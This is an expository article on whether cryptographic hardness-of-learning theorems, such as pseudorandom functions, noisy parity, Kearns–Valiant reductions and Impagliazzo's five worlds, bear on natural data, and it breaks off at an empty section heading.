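# Do cryptographic hardness-of-learning results apply to natural data?

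## The question and the concepts it needs

Hardness-of-learning results are theorems showing that a short, fast rule can produce data that no algorithm can predict in a realistic amount of computing time. They rest on assumptions borrowed from cryptography and cover every learning method, including neural networks. Computer scientists have proved such theorems since the 1980s, but the theorems' relevance to text, photographs or laboratory measurements is much less settled.

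One example uses a block cipher, a procedure that scrambles a fixed-size block of bits with a secret key so that anyone with the key can unscramble it. A short, fast program can use the cipher to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write out the results in sequence. Someone with the key can compute every bit in advance, but there is no known efficient way to predict the next bit better than chance without the key, even after reading gigabytes of the output. Such data are in daily use. JAX, a software library for machine learning, makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, ..., N with the random seed as the key (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*).

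Text, images and physical records also come from processes with hidden inputs, and some of those processes follow short rules. Are the resulting data ever like the cipher's output, in whole or in part? Answering this requires terms from learning theory and cryptography.

### Sources, predictors and loss

A *source* is the process that produces the data, treated as a probability distribution. Picking documents at random from the internet is a source, and so is running the cipher with a fresh random key for each output file.

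A source is *efficiently samplable* if a program can produce it from random coin tosses in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The cipher source is efficiently samplable because a program can toss 256 coins to get a key and then encrypt. A distribution meets the stricter condition of being *efficiently computable* if a polynomial-time program can calculate the probability that an output begins with any given string of symbols, and hence the probability of any next symbol given the symbols so far. Tosses of a biased coin meet this condition. So does the output of a language model, because the model calculates next-token probabilities at every step. For this reason *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, leaves aside the details of neural networks and models a trained network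 as an efficiently computable distribution.

A source can be easy to sample even when the probability of its next bit is hard to calculate, and much of the subject depends on this difference. Anyone can sample the cipher source, but the obvious way to calculate the probability of its next bit is to run through all 2^256 keys and count those that fit the output so far.

A *bounded learner* is a learning algorithm limited to polynomial time and polynomially many examples. One example is a training run whose data and computing steps both grow as the square of the input length.

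*Loss* means average cross-entropy, the number of bits a model needs per symbol of fresh data. If the model gave probability p to the symbol that then appeared, that symbol costs log₂(1/p) bits. Take a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. A predictor that puts even odds on every toss has a loss of 1 bit. A predictor that puts 0.9 on heads has a loss of about 0.47 bits, and no predictor can do better, because 0.47 bits is the entropy of the coin. That minimum is the *entropy floor*, the lowest loss that a predictor with unlimited computing time could reach. The *KL divergence* is the excess over the floor, here about 0.53 bits for the even-odds predictor. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, give the relation for a source D and a model M:

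loss = H(D) + KL(D ‖ M)

where H(D) is the entropy. They count over whole samples; division by the length gives the figures per symbol.

A training run shows only the sum of the entropy and the KL divergence. This hardly matters for the coin, whose entropy anyone can estimate from a few thousand tosses, but it matters a great deal for the cipher. A million-bit file made from a fresh 256-bit key has an entropy of at most 256 bits, or about 0.0003 bits per symbol. An efficient predictor's loss stays at about 1 bit per symbol, and although nearly all of that is KL divergence, the file looks like pure noise. Finzi and colleagues prove more generally that when a secure generator stretches k random bits to n, the Shannon entropy is k, but the best polynomial-time model still needs at least n − 2 bits, less a negligible correction.

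### Learning from labelled examples

Most hardness theorems use the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model of learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes it in full. The learner knows a class of functions but not which function f in that class, called the target, labels the data. It receives inputs x drawn independently from an unknown distribution, each with its label f(x). It must output a hypothesis that disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the same distribution (the accuracy requirement). Because a random sample may be unrepresentative, the learner has to succeed only with probability 1 − δ (the confidence requirement). In the basic model, it must do so for every target in the class and every input distribution. Researchers have also studied easier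 variants, in which the inputs follow one known distribution or the learner may ask for the labels of inputs it chooses.

Running time counts separately from the number of examples, and the number of examples is rarely the obstacle. For a finite class of hypotheses H, any hypothesis in H that fits

(1/ε) · (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

random examples meets both requirements. With 2^256 hypotheses and ε = δ = 0.01 that comes to about 18,200 examples, a small dataset. A learner with unlimited time could try the hypotheses one by one until it found one that fits. The hardness results concern learners that cannot afford the search.

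### One-way functions and what cryptographers build from them

A *one-way function* is easy to compute and hard to invert on a random input. The standard candidate is multiplication of two large random primes, because computing the product is fast and nobody knows a fast way to recover the factors on an ordinary computer. Formally, "hard to invert" means that every polynomial-time algorithm given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to f(x). Negligible means smaller than one over any fixed power of the input length, for long enough inputs.

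A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips with more than negligible advantage. In Andrew Yao's equivalent definition, which is closer to machine learning, no polynomial-time predictor given the string so far can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. The cipher that encrypts 1, 2, 3 is meant to be a generator in this sense, with the key as the seed.

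A *pseudorandom function* is a keyed function that no efficient test can distinguish from a random function by its input-output behaviour, even when the test can choose the inputs. With n-bit keys there are at most 2^n such functions, a vanishing fraction of the 2^(2^n) functions from n bits to one bit. By the formula above, a number of examples roughly proportional to n is enough to identify one of them to good accuracy. Valiant nevertheless remarked in 1984 that no bounded learner can learn them, because predicting their values would distinguish them from random functions. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators and pseudorandom functions.

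### Parity, with and without noise

A *parity* is a much simpler function than a cipher, and it shows how little can separate easy learning problems from hard ones. It picks out a hidden subset of the n input bits and returns 1 if the number of ones in that subset is odd, and 0 if it is even.

Parity is easy to learn from clean examples. We can write the hidden subset as a string c of n bits, with a 1 for every position that counts. Each labelled example is then a linear equation in the bits of c, with arithmetic modulo 2. If n = 3 and the learner sees 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0, the equations are c₁ + c₂ = 1, c₂ + c₃ = 1 and c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0. Adding the first and last gives c₃ = 1. The second equation then gives c₂ = 0, and the first gives c₁ = 1, so the hidden subset consists of the first and third bits. This method of adding equations to cancel unknowns is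 called Gaussian elimination, and it takes time polynomial in n.

In the *noisy parity* problem, each label is flipped independently with some probability η below one half. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, show exactly how elimination then fails. When the learner adds s examples together, the sum of their labels is correct with probability

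1/2 + 1/2 · (1 − 2η)^s

so every addition pushes the result closer to a coin toss. Take n = 256 and η = 1/4. Elimination typically expresses a new example as a sum of about 128 old ones, and the summed label beats a coin toss by 2^−129. No feasible number of repetitions could detect that. Guessing a subset and improving the guess step by step does not help either. On uniformly random inputs, any two different parities agree exactly half the time, so a subset that is wrong in one position scores no better than one that is wrong everywhere.

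A number of examples proportional to n is still enough to identify the right subset, provided the learner can test all 2^n candidates. Blum and colleagues found a faster algorithm. It collects a huge stock of examples, splits each input into blocks, and adds together pairs that agree on a block, so that the block cancels. For n = 256, their parameters give four blocks of 64 bits, and each attempt needs 2^66 examples. The target vector is then a sum of only 8 examples, and the sum of their labels is correct with probability 1/2 + 1/512, an edge that repetition can amplify. In general, the algorithm needs 2^(O(n/log n)) time and data, which improves on 2^n but is still far from polynomial. Servedio gives this as the best known result for constant noise rates and reports a common belief that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

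### The unproved assumption

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, or that noisy parity is hard. Servedio explains why the theory needs some assumption of this kind. P equals NP if a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In that case, for any reasonable class of functions, a fast algorithm could find a hypothesis that fits the examples, and by the counting formula that hypothesis would also predict well. Such classes can therefore be hard to learn only if P differs from NP.

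Mazor and colleagues describe the existence of one-way functions as widely conjectured. The main support for the conjecture is that many people have tried to break the candidates and failed. The question was still open at the end of November 2026. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, report AI-assisted proofs on a close relative of the P versus NP problem, as well as unconfirmed speculation that laboratories were holding back cryptographic results. They also quote Nicky Mouha, a former government cryptographer, as saying that a proof of P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice.

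### Two views and three questions

Suppose that the conjecture is true. People who accept it still disagree about its relevance to natural data.

According to the *artifact view*, hard sources exist only because proofs construct them from functions that people chose for being hard to analyze. Natural data have no such designer, so the theorems carry no information about them.

On the *embedding view*, natural data contain hard instances, such as encrypted messages or the hashes (short digital fingerprints of files) in ordinary documents and code. The theorems then apply to at least that part of the data.

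Arguments on both sides often conflate three questions that have different answers: whether a good predictor exists, whether a learner can find it, and whether a good predictor reveals the *generative mechanism*. The generative mechanism is the procedure, including its hidden variables, that produced the data.

A good efficient predictor may not exist, in which case more training data would not help. Mazor and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, then on some efficiently samplable source every efficient next-token predictor has an excess loss that grows at least in proportion to the length of the sample. Yet an efficient compressor can shrink the same data to their entropy. This can happen, for example, when a file contains a pseudorandom generator's output followed by the seed. The compressor can read the whole file and store only the seed, but the predictor must predict each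 bit of the output before it sees the seed.

When the cipher uses one fixed key for every file it will ever produce, unlike when it uses fresh keys, the obstacle is finding a predictor that exists. A short program containing the key predicts every bit perfectly, but a bounded learner that sees only the output has no known way to find that program, and for a pseudorandom function it provably has none.

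A predictor can be as good as possible without containing any of the mechanism that generates the data. Servedio describes a function from the RSA cryptosystem that cubes a number x and keeps the remainder after division by N, where N is the product of two suitable large primes. This function only reorders the numbers that share no factor with N, so each comes out exactly once. If a source picks such an x uniformly at random and prints the result, all possible outputs are equally likely. A predictor that assigns them equal probabilities therefore reaches the entropy floor, with zero KL divergence, but contains neither the cubing rule nor any means of recovering x.

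## How the hardness proofs work and what they claim

The proof that no bounded learner can learn a pseudorandom function takes only a few lines. It turns a successful learner into a test that breaks the function.

### From a learner to a distinguisher

*How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) showed how to build pseudorandom functions from any one-way function. The one-way function yields a generator that doubles the length of its seed, and the secret key serves as the first seed. For each bit of the input, a program runs the generator on the current seed and keeps half of the result as the next seed, the left half if the bit is 0 and the right half if it is 1. The last seed supplies the output. An n-bit input takes only n runs of the generator, so a small circuit with the key built in can compute the function. A circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT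 gates without loops, and "small" means that the number of gates grows polynomially with n.

Valiant drew the consequence for learning in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Suppose that an efficient learner meets the PAC requirements for every small circuit. Someone gives us access to a function g, which is either a pseudorandom function with a random key or a truly random function. We can find out which as follows:

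1. Pick m random inputs and ask for the value of g on each.
2. Run the learner on these m labelled examples, with ε = δ = 0.1, to get a hypothesis h.
3. Pick a fresh random input x and compare h(x) with g(x).
4. Guess "pseudorandom" if they agree and "random" if they differ.

If g is pseudorandom, a small circuit computes it, so with probability at least 0.9 the learner outputs a hypothesis h that is right on at least 90% of inputs. Then h(x) and g(x) agree with probability at least 0.81. If g is truly random, g(x) is a coin toss that the learner has no information about unless x is one of the m training inputs, so they agree with probability at most 1/2 + m/2^n. The gap between the two cases is about 0.31, but a pseudorandom function allows only a negligible gap, so the learner cannot exist.

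The argument assumes nothing about the form of h except that it runs in polynomial time, so the learner may output a neural network, a decision tree or any other polynomial-time program. Theorists call such a hardness result representation-independent. They call a learner with this freedom improper, while a *proper* learner must output a member of the class it is learning.

The result applies even to learners with low accuracy. Qian (2026) points out in *Information Loss Is All You Need* that an efficient learner that predicts fresh labels even slightly better than chance could distinguish pseudorandom labels from random ones. The result also holds if the learner can choose its own inputs, because Goldreich and colleagues proved their functions secure against testers that can choose theirs.

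### Simpler functions from public-key encryption

Small circuits can carry out any polynomial-time computation, so it is perhaps unsurprising that some are hard to learn. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (presented in 1989, journal version 1994), Kearns and Valiant looked for the simplest functions that cryptography makes hard to learn.

The hardness proofs began with public-key encryption. Alice publishes a program for encrypting messages but keeps the secret that makes decryption easy. Eve, an eavesdropper, can use the program to encrypt messages of her choice. Each ciphertext, paired with its original message, gives her a labelled example of the decryption function. If an efficient algorithm could learn decryption from such examples, Eve could use it to read messages sent to Alice. Kearns and Valiant call this learning problem "fair" because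 Alice's secret gives a small circuit that decrypts correctly. A one-time pad, which masks every bit with a fresh random bit, would also defeat Eve, but only because no small circuit for decryption exists.

RSA encryption with exponent 3 shows how they made the hard function simpler. Take N = 5 × 11 = 55. To encrypt the message 7, Bob computes 7³ = 343 and keeps the remainder after division by 55, which is 13. Alice knows the factors 5 and 11, so she can compute the decryption exponent

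d = (2 · 4 · 10 + 1) / 3 = 27

and 13^27 leaves the remainder 7. For large primes, nobody knows an efficient way to decrypt without the factors.

The usual way to raise a number to a large power is to square it repeatedly, and each squaring has to wait for the one before. This seems to need a deep circuit, one with long chains of gates. Kearns and Valiant moved the squaring into the input. Along with 13, the learner receives 13², 13⁴, 13⁸ and 13¹⁶ modulo 55, which are 4, 16, 36 and 31. Eve can compute these from 13 herself, so they don't help her break the encryption. But decryption now only requires multiplying the right numbers together. Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, 13²⁷ has the same remainder modulo 55 as 13 · 4 · 36 · 31, which is 7.

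As Servedio explains, circuits whose depth grows only as log n can do this multiplication. Such circuits can compute the same functions as Boolean formulas of polynomial size, so an efficient learner for Boolean formulas would break RSA. Kearns and Valiant used similar arguments for finite automata, which read their input once from left to right and have a limited number of internal states, and for threshold circuits of constant depth, which they describe as simplified neural networks. All these results apply even to learners that do only slightly better than guessing.

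### Fixing the input distribution

Moving the squaring into the input makes the hard examples lists of successive squares, and a random list of numbers almost never has that form. The theorem rules out a learner that works for every input distribution, but some learner might still do well when the inputs are uniformly random.

The input distribution can greatly affect how fast known algorithms learn. A DNF formula is an OR of several ANDs, called terms. On uniformly random inputs, a term that checks t bits is true with probability only 2^−t, so a learner can ignore long terms with little loss of accuracy. Servedio reports an algorithm built on this observation that learns polynomial-size DNF formulas in time n^(O(log(n/ε))), which is slightly more than polynomial. Under an arbitrary distribution, long terms can be true often, and the best known algorithm takes time exponential in roughly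 the cube root of n.

In 1993, Kharitonov used pseudorandom generators to prove hardness for uniform inputs. He showed that if factoring is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn circuits of majority gates of some constant depth, even when the inputs are uniform and the learner can ask for the circuit's output on any input it chooses. An existing algorithm could already learn constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates in slightly more than polynomial time. Under a stronger assumption about factoring, Kharitonov showed that this running time is close to the best possible.

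Qian gives a result of the same type for neural networks with two hidden layers. The inputs are uniform over a finite grid, and the labels contain no noise. Exhaustive search can identify the network from a number of examples proportional to the length of the secret, but no efficient learner, even on a quantum computer, can predict the network's outputs well. The result assumes that it is hard to approximate the shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof is new and more than 130 pages long, so outside experts have had little time to check it. If the proof is correct, the hard functions include modest examples of the kind of networks people train.

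### Hardness from random puzzles

In *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*, Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2014) observe that the learning problem cryptography directly yields is "usually artificial", so researchers need a further reduction to reach a natural one. The paper proposes starting from random logic puzzles instead.

Solving a constraint satisfaction problem means finding values for n variables that meet every constraint in a list. A constraint might be "x₁ is true or x₅ is false or x₉ is true". If the constraints are random and there are enough of them, almost certainly no values meet them all. Uriel Feige conjectured in 2002 that for constraints of this type, no efficient algorithm can tell such a random list from one that can be satisfied.

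Daniely and colleagues relate this task to telling correctly labelled examples from randomly labelled ones. Roughly, each constraint becomes a labelled example, and a satisfying assignment becomes a function that fits all the examples. If such a function exists, an efficient learner has to find a good predictor. If the puzzle is random, so are the labels, and a hypothesis formed from some of the examples predicts the others no better than chance. The hypothesis's error on those other examples therefore shows whether the puzzle was satisfiable or random.

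This approach showed hardness for very simple classes, including DNF formulas whose number of terms grows with n, however slowly, and regions bounded by a slowly growing number of flat surfaces. But Daniely and colleagues relied on a much stronger assumption than Feige's, and it was false. Servedio recounts that Allen and colleagues soon found an efficient algorithm for the puzzles assumed to be hard. In 2016 Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz used a more standard assumption about random puzzles to show hardness for DNF formulas with somewhat more than log n terms, and in 2021 Daniely and Vardi used a slightly different one to show it for the original range. Servedio judges that the newer assumptions have withstood considerable scrutiny. They are much younger than the assumption that factoring is hard.

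### What "worst-case" means here

PAC learning demands success on the worst function in a class, so its hardness results sound like statements about rare, contrived cases. Whether they are depends on the order of the quantifiers. A class is efficiently learnable if

there is an efficient learner A such that, for every function f in the class and every input distribution D, A succeeds on f and D.

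The negation of this is a weak hardness statement:

**for every** efficient learner A, **there are** a function f in the class and an input distribution D on which A fails.

Here f and D may depend on A. Pseudorandom functions satisfy a much stronger statement, in which the source comes first:

There is an efficiently samplable distribution P over functions, and an input distribution D, such that every efficient learner fails on D for nearly all functions drawn from P.

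Blum, Furst and colleagues show in *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems* (1993) how little the weak statement guarantees. A learner for DNF formulas would count as a failure even if it succeeded whenever n is even, and on all but a few scattered formulas when n is odd. If every other learner also had its own small set of exceptions, the class would be hard to learn even though no single source was hard for all learners. Daniely and colleagues draw the same distinction. To prove a lower bound on learning, one can choose a problem that defeats a given algorithm after seeing the algorithm, but a cryptographer needs one distribution that defeats every algorithm.

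The strong statement has to involve a random choice of function, because for any single function with a small circuit, a trivial learner can ignore the data and print that circuit. A source can be hard for every learner only if the key is uncertain, so the hard source is the whole procedure of drawing a key at random and then labelling inputs with it.

The pseudorandom-function theorem is worst-case over sources, because it asserts only that some source defeats every efficient learner. Within that source it is average-case, because a random key is hard, and in fact nearly every key is. If a learner reached 90% accuracy on one key in a million, we could test its hypothesis on 1,000 fresh inputs and guess "pseudorandom" if at least 750 predictions were right. A truly random function would pass this test with probability below 10^−50, while the pseudorandom function would pass with probability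 of at least about one in a million. That gap does not shrink as n grows, so it is not negligible and the function would be insecure.

Karchmer (2023), in *Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs*, shows that proofs in the style of Kearns and Valiant also supply an efficiently samplable distribution over functions that is hard to learn, although the original results are stated for the worst function in a class. Karchmer also describes classes that have no such distribution. In these classes, a simple two-layer threshold circuit computes a function's value from its description and an input. For any efficiently samplable distribution over such a class, an efficient learner succeeds on most of the functions drawn.

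The weak statement implies that no efficient learner is guaranteed to succeed on the whole class. If one learner fails on a particular source, another may still succeed on it. Under the strong statement, every efficient learner fails on the hard source, including learners that nobody has invented yet. Neither statement establishes what share of small circuits, or of sources in nature, is hard.

The strong statement is also enough to build cryptography, as Blum, Furst and colleagues proved. Their generator uses part of its seed to choose a function f from the hard distribution and the rest as uniformly random inputs. It outputs the inputs, followed by their labels under f. With a 256-bit key and 1,000 inputs of 256 bits each, a seed of 256,256 bits becomes an output of 257,000 bits. Anyone who could distinguish this output from random bits could use some of the labels to predict others a little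 better than chance. So if labels this hard to predict exist, pseudorandom generators exist too.

It is less clear whether the weak statement is enough for cryptography. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) claims the first general equivalence between the hardness of learning and the existence of pseudorandom functions, for what it calls typical circuit classes. One remaining obstacle in the standard PAC model is that the input distribution on which a learner fails may be impossible to sample efficiently, in which case no fast process could produce the hard data.

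### Why P ≠ NP has not been enough

The assumption that P differs from NP is weaker and more familiar than the assumption that one-way functions exist, and it is enough to prove hardness for proper learners. Servedio gives an example from early work by Pitt and Valiant. The task is to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. This problem is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would solve every problem in NP efficiently. Each point becomes a positive example, a string of ones with a single 0 at that point's position. Each link becomes a negative example, a string of ones with zeros at the positions of its two ends. Three colours suffice exactly when some DNF formula with three terms fits all the examples. A learner that had to answer with such a formula would therefore solve the colouring problem.

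This argument does not rule out efficient learning when the learner may output a hypothesis in another form. Kearns and Valiant note that learning two-term DNF formulas is NP-hard for a proper learner, which must output a two-term DNF formula itself, but possible in polynomial time if the learner may use other hypotheses.

*On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions* (Applebaum, Barak and Xiao, 2008) examined whether P ≠ NP could also imply hardness for improper learners. The usual proof would be a reduction that turns each instance of an NP-complete problem into a program that samples labelled examples, so that a learner's response to them reveals the answer to the instance.

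Suppose that such a reduction exists but one-way functions do not. The sampling program is then easy to invert. Given an input x, we can find coin tosses that make the program produce x, rerun the program on those tosses and read off the label. Since the label depends only on x, it is the right one. We can therefore predict the labels, and so solve the original problem, without the learner. The inversion works for typical instances rather than all of them, so Applebaum and colleagues conclude that if the reduction exists and some problem in NP is hard on average, then one-way functions exist. Nobody knows how to prove that average-case hardness in NP implies one-way functions, and a proof would be a breakthrough in cryptography.

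This applies to reductions that call the learner in a constant number of rounds. A reduction of the simplest kind, which calls the learner once and only checks whether it succeeded, would even collapse the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite tower of complexity classes above NP, to its second level. Most complexity theorists consider that implausible. Reductions with many rounds, each depending on earlier answers, remain possible, as does a world in which P differs from NP but one-way functions do not exist.

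Lattice-based results such as Qian's rest on the assumption that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, since a learner that succeeded on random keys would solve every instance of those problems. But nobody has derived this assumption from P ≠ NP.

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) got around the barrier by limiting the learner's data. They start from satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. They encode each formula's first solution with an error-correcting code, so that a large enough part of the encoding determines the rest. In an informative example, the input is the formula and a position, and the label is the bit of the encoded solution at that position. All other inputs have the label 0.

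A learner with unlimited time needs only one informative example, because it can read the formula from it and solve it. With a number of examples proportional to n, a fast learner can collect most of the stretched solution and decode the rest. With only about log n examples, the learner has to solve the formula. Blanc and colleagues prove that learning from so few examples takes more than polynomial time unless randomized algorithms can solve NP problems efficiently. Under the stronger assumption that satisfiability takes exponential time, the learner needs exponential time even with a small constant times n examples.

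The proof feeds the learner m guessed labels, which are all correct with probability about 2^−m. The method is therefore feasible when m is around log n and useless when m is much larger. Because of this limit on m, the result does not contradict that of Applebaum and colleagues. The proof gives the first hardness result for improper learners based on NP-hardness alone, but the hardness disappears once the learner has enough examples, whereas a pseudorandom function stays hard to learn however much data the learner collects.

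When data is unlimited, worst-case assumptions about NP-complete problems such as satisfiability still yield hardness only for learners with restricted hypotheses. In *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues (2026) show that learning formulas of size n without NOT gates takes time at least n^(Ω(log n)) if the learner must output a circuit that also has no NOT gates and is not too large. Their proof assumes that satisfiability takes exponential time even for randomized algorithms. They consider the same result beyond reach for now if the learner can output any hypothesis.

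### What follows and what does not

If one-way functions exist, the theorems have these consequences:

- No efficient algorithm has a guarantee for all small circuits. A larger network, a better training method or polynomially more data cannot supply one.
- Anyone can write a short program whose labels every efficient learner will fail to predict, even with uniform inputs, no noise and a free choice of examples.
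- A proof that some training method works must rely on a property of the source beyond its having a short, fast program.

Other conclusions do not follow:

- The theorems imply nothing about one given dataset. They concern what happens as n grows without limit, and they provide no test for whether a particular source is among the hard ones.
- They do not imply that most short programs produce hard data. The class of small circuits also contains constant functions and noiseless parities, and the proofs need only one hard family within it.
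- A model's success on text or images does not count against the theorems, because they never claimed that those sources were hard.
- A model's failure is not evidence of a cryptographic source either. The model may be too small, or the examples too few.

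## Impagliazzo's five worlds and what each allows a learner

Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or that one-way functions exist if it does. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, sorted the remaining possibilities into five "worlds". Which world we live in greatly affects what a computationally bounded learner can do.

### The five worlds

In *Algorithmica*, P = NP or, nearly equivalently, fast randomized algorithms solve every NP problem. One-way functions cannot exist there, because checking that f(x) = y is easy, and if P = NP, finding such an x is easy too (Kabanets and Andrews 2011, *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*).

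In *Heuristica*, P differs from NP, so some NP problems have hard instances, but nobody can produce them efficiently. For every NP problem and every efficient way of generating instances, a fast algorithm solves nearly all the instances generated.

In *Pessiland*, some efficient process produces hard instances, but there are no one-way functions. A one-way function f would let Alice create a hard puzzle whose answer she knows, by picking x, publishing f(x), and asking for an input that f maps to that value. Lance Fortnow explains in *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Computational Complexity, 2004) that people in Pessiland can easily create hard problems, but not hard problems whose solutions they know. Problems without known solutions are useless for encryption, because the intended recipient could not solve them either.

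In *Minicrypt*, one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not. Two people who already share a key can send each other secret messages. In *Cryptomania*, public-key encryption also exists, so people who share no key can exchange secrets over a public channel.

For a bounded learner, the worlds compare as follows:

| World | Defining facts | What a bounded learner can do |
|---|---|---|
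| Algorithmica | P = NP | Find a small hypothesis that fits the data whenever one exists, and so learn every small circuit on every input distribution |
| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but NP problems are easy on average | Learn every small circuit, provided the examples come from an efficiently samplable source |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Learn nearly all of the sources that an efficient process generates |
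| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Learn special classes such as noiseless parities; some efficiently samplable sources defeat every bounded learner |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | The same as in Minicrypt; some small predictors stay out of reach even for a learner that has the program generating the data |

### Learning by inverting the source

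For learning, the most important boundary is between Pessiland and Minicrypt. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom functions, which no bounded learner can learn, because a successful learner could distinguish them from random functions. If one-way functions don't exist, bounded learners succeed on nearly all of the sources that an efficient process generates.

The proofs use the same inversion argument as Applebaum and colleagues. A learner that knows the source's program finds coin tosses that would make the program produce the data so far, then uses them to predict the continuation instead of a label.

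The learner has to choose at random among all the sequences of coin tosses that fit the data so far. Suppose 1,000 sequences fit, and 900 of them continue with a 1. A random choice gives 1 with probability 0.9, which is the correct forecast. An inverter that always returned the same sequence might return one of the other 100. Impagliazzo and Luby proved in 1989 that if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient inverter can make this choice almost uniformly.

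Blum, Furst and colleagues proved a first version of the learning result in 1993, in the same paper that built a generator from hard learning problems. If there are no one-way functions, some efficient test can distinguish the generator's output, a list of inputs followed by their labels, from random bits. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) show in their survey, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, how an argument by Yao turns this test into a learner.

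Suppose there are 1,000 labels, and the test accepts real output 20 percentage points more often than random bits. Replacing all the labels with coin tosses, one at a time starting from the last, lowers the acceptance rate by those 20 points, an average of 0.02 points per replacement. So at a typical position, the test accepts slightly more often if the label there is right. To label a new input, the learner puts it at a random position and fills in the later labels with coin tosses. It then tries a random label for the new input, keeping it if the test accepts and flipping it if the test rejects. This gives the right label about 50.02% of the time.

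That edge is tiny, but it shrinks only polynomially as the problem grows, so it counts as weak learning. The learner in the original proof by Blum, Furst and colleagues inverts a function directly and predicts accurately, but it is designed for one known distribution over functions, and the source must choose the function independently of the inputs.

### Universal extrapolation

A learner facing natural data does not have the program that generated the data. Impagliazzo and Levin suggested in 1990 that the learner does not need it. They called their method *universal extrapolation* but published no details. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) gave a formal definition and a proof.

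The method predicts as if the data came from a random program. Toss t coins, run the resulting string as a program on a universal computer for t steps, and print the output. This procedure defines a distribution Q over strings, which favours the outputs of short programs. A particular program of d bits appears at the start of the coin tosses with probability about 2^−d. If the real source D has a program of d bits that runs well within the time limit, then for every string x

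Q(x) ≥ 2^(−O(d)) · D(x)

Taking logarithms turns this into a bound on loss. Predicting with Q instead of D adds at most O(d) bits of loss in total over a sequence of any length. The average excess per symbol over m symbols is therefore O(d)/m, which tends to zero as m grows. Ray Solomonoff used the same reasoning in the 1960s for predictors with unlimited time.

Suppose a source encrypts 1, 2, 3 and so on with a random key, and the cipher's program and key together take up 10,000 bits. Ignoring constant factors, Q's total loss on a million-bit file exceeds the entropy by at most about 10,000 bits, or 0.01 bits per symbol. An efficient predictor that matched Q would therefore break the cipher.

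In Pessiland such a predictor exists. The procedure that defines Q is a fast function of its coin tosses, so without one-way functions it can be inverted efficiently. The learner needs to invert only this function, whatever the source of the data. Given the data so far, the inverter finds a random program, and coin tosses for it to use, that together would have produced the data. The learner then runs the program further to predict the next symbols.

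One difficulty remains. The inverter may fail on a small share of the strings that Q produces, but the data come from D, which might produce exactly those strings. Hirahara and Nanashima rule this out with a quantity called *computational depth*:

depth of x = log₂(1/Q(x)) − K(x)

where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, however long it runs. A deep string has a short description that takes a very long time to unpack. For a given allowance of running time, the extrapolator fails only on strings above some depth. An efficient process hardly ever prints such a string, since the probability that its output has depth greater than k is at most about t · 2^−k. The learner's running time grows exponentially with depth, but typical depths are only logarithmic in the length of the data, so the total is polynomial.

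To predict a label, the learner should draw many continuations and take the majority, rather than answer with a single draw. If a label is 1 two-thirds of the time, a random draw from the correct forecast is right with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, whereas always answering 1 is right with probability 2/3. Hirahara and Nanashima generalize this with a "cheating learner" that can sample the true next symbol as often as it likes. In Pessiland, an honest learner can do anything that an efficient cheating learner can do, by calling the extrapolator instead.

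The result is a list of tasks that are all feasible exactly when one-way functions do not exist. The easiest is to predict, slightly better than chance, the output of circuits drawn from one known distribution, when inputs are uniform and the learner can ask for labels. A much harder one is to match the best possible predictor when an unknown process generates both inputs and noisy labels. If the easy task is always feasible, so is the hard one. Hirahara and Nanashima propose renaming Pessiland "Learnabilica" because weather forecasts and recommendation systems would work so well there.

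### How much hidden state the theorem allows

The learner in this theorem may have to watch a source for a long time. To come within ε of the true forecast with probability 1 − δ, it needs a number of observations proportional to

s / (ε²δ)

where s is the length in bits of the source's hidden initial state. Fresh coin tosses at each step do not count towards s, but secrets that persist from the start do. If ε = δ = 0.1 and the hidden state fills a gigabyte, the formula gives eight trillion observations before any constant factor.

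Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, objects that the result covers only sources with a relatively small initial state, while a theory of machine learning has to deal with complex ones. The theorem allows s to be any polynomial in the size of the problem, so the objection concerns scale. The state of an atmosphere or a society may be larger than any dataset people could collect about it.

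More computing power would not remove this obstacle. Hirahara and Nanashima show that the number of examples their learner uses to predict labels, which is proportional to s/ε², is optimal up to a constant factor. A learner given only the size of the source's hidden state would need about as many even with unlimited time. Their learner's running time is also a weakness, because it depends exponentially on the depth of the source's program, which is constant for any one source but could be enormous.

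### Five learning paradises

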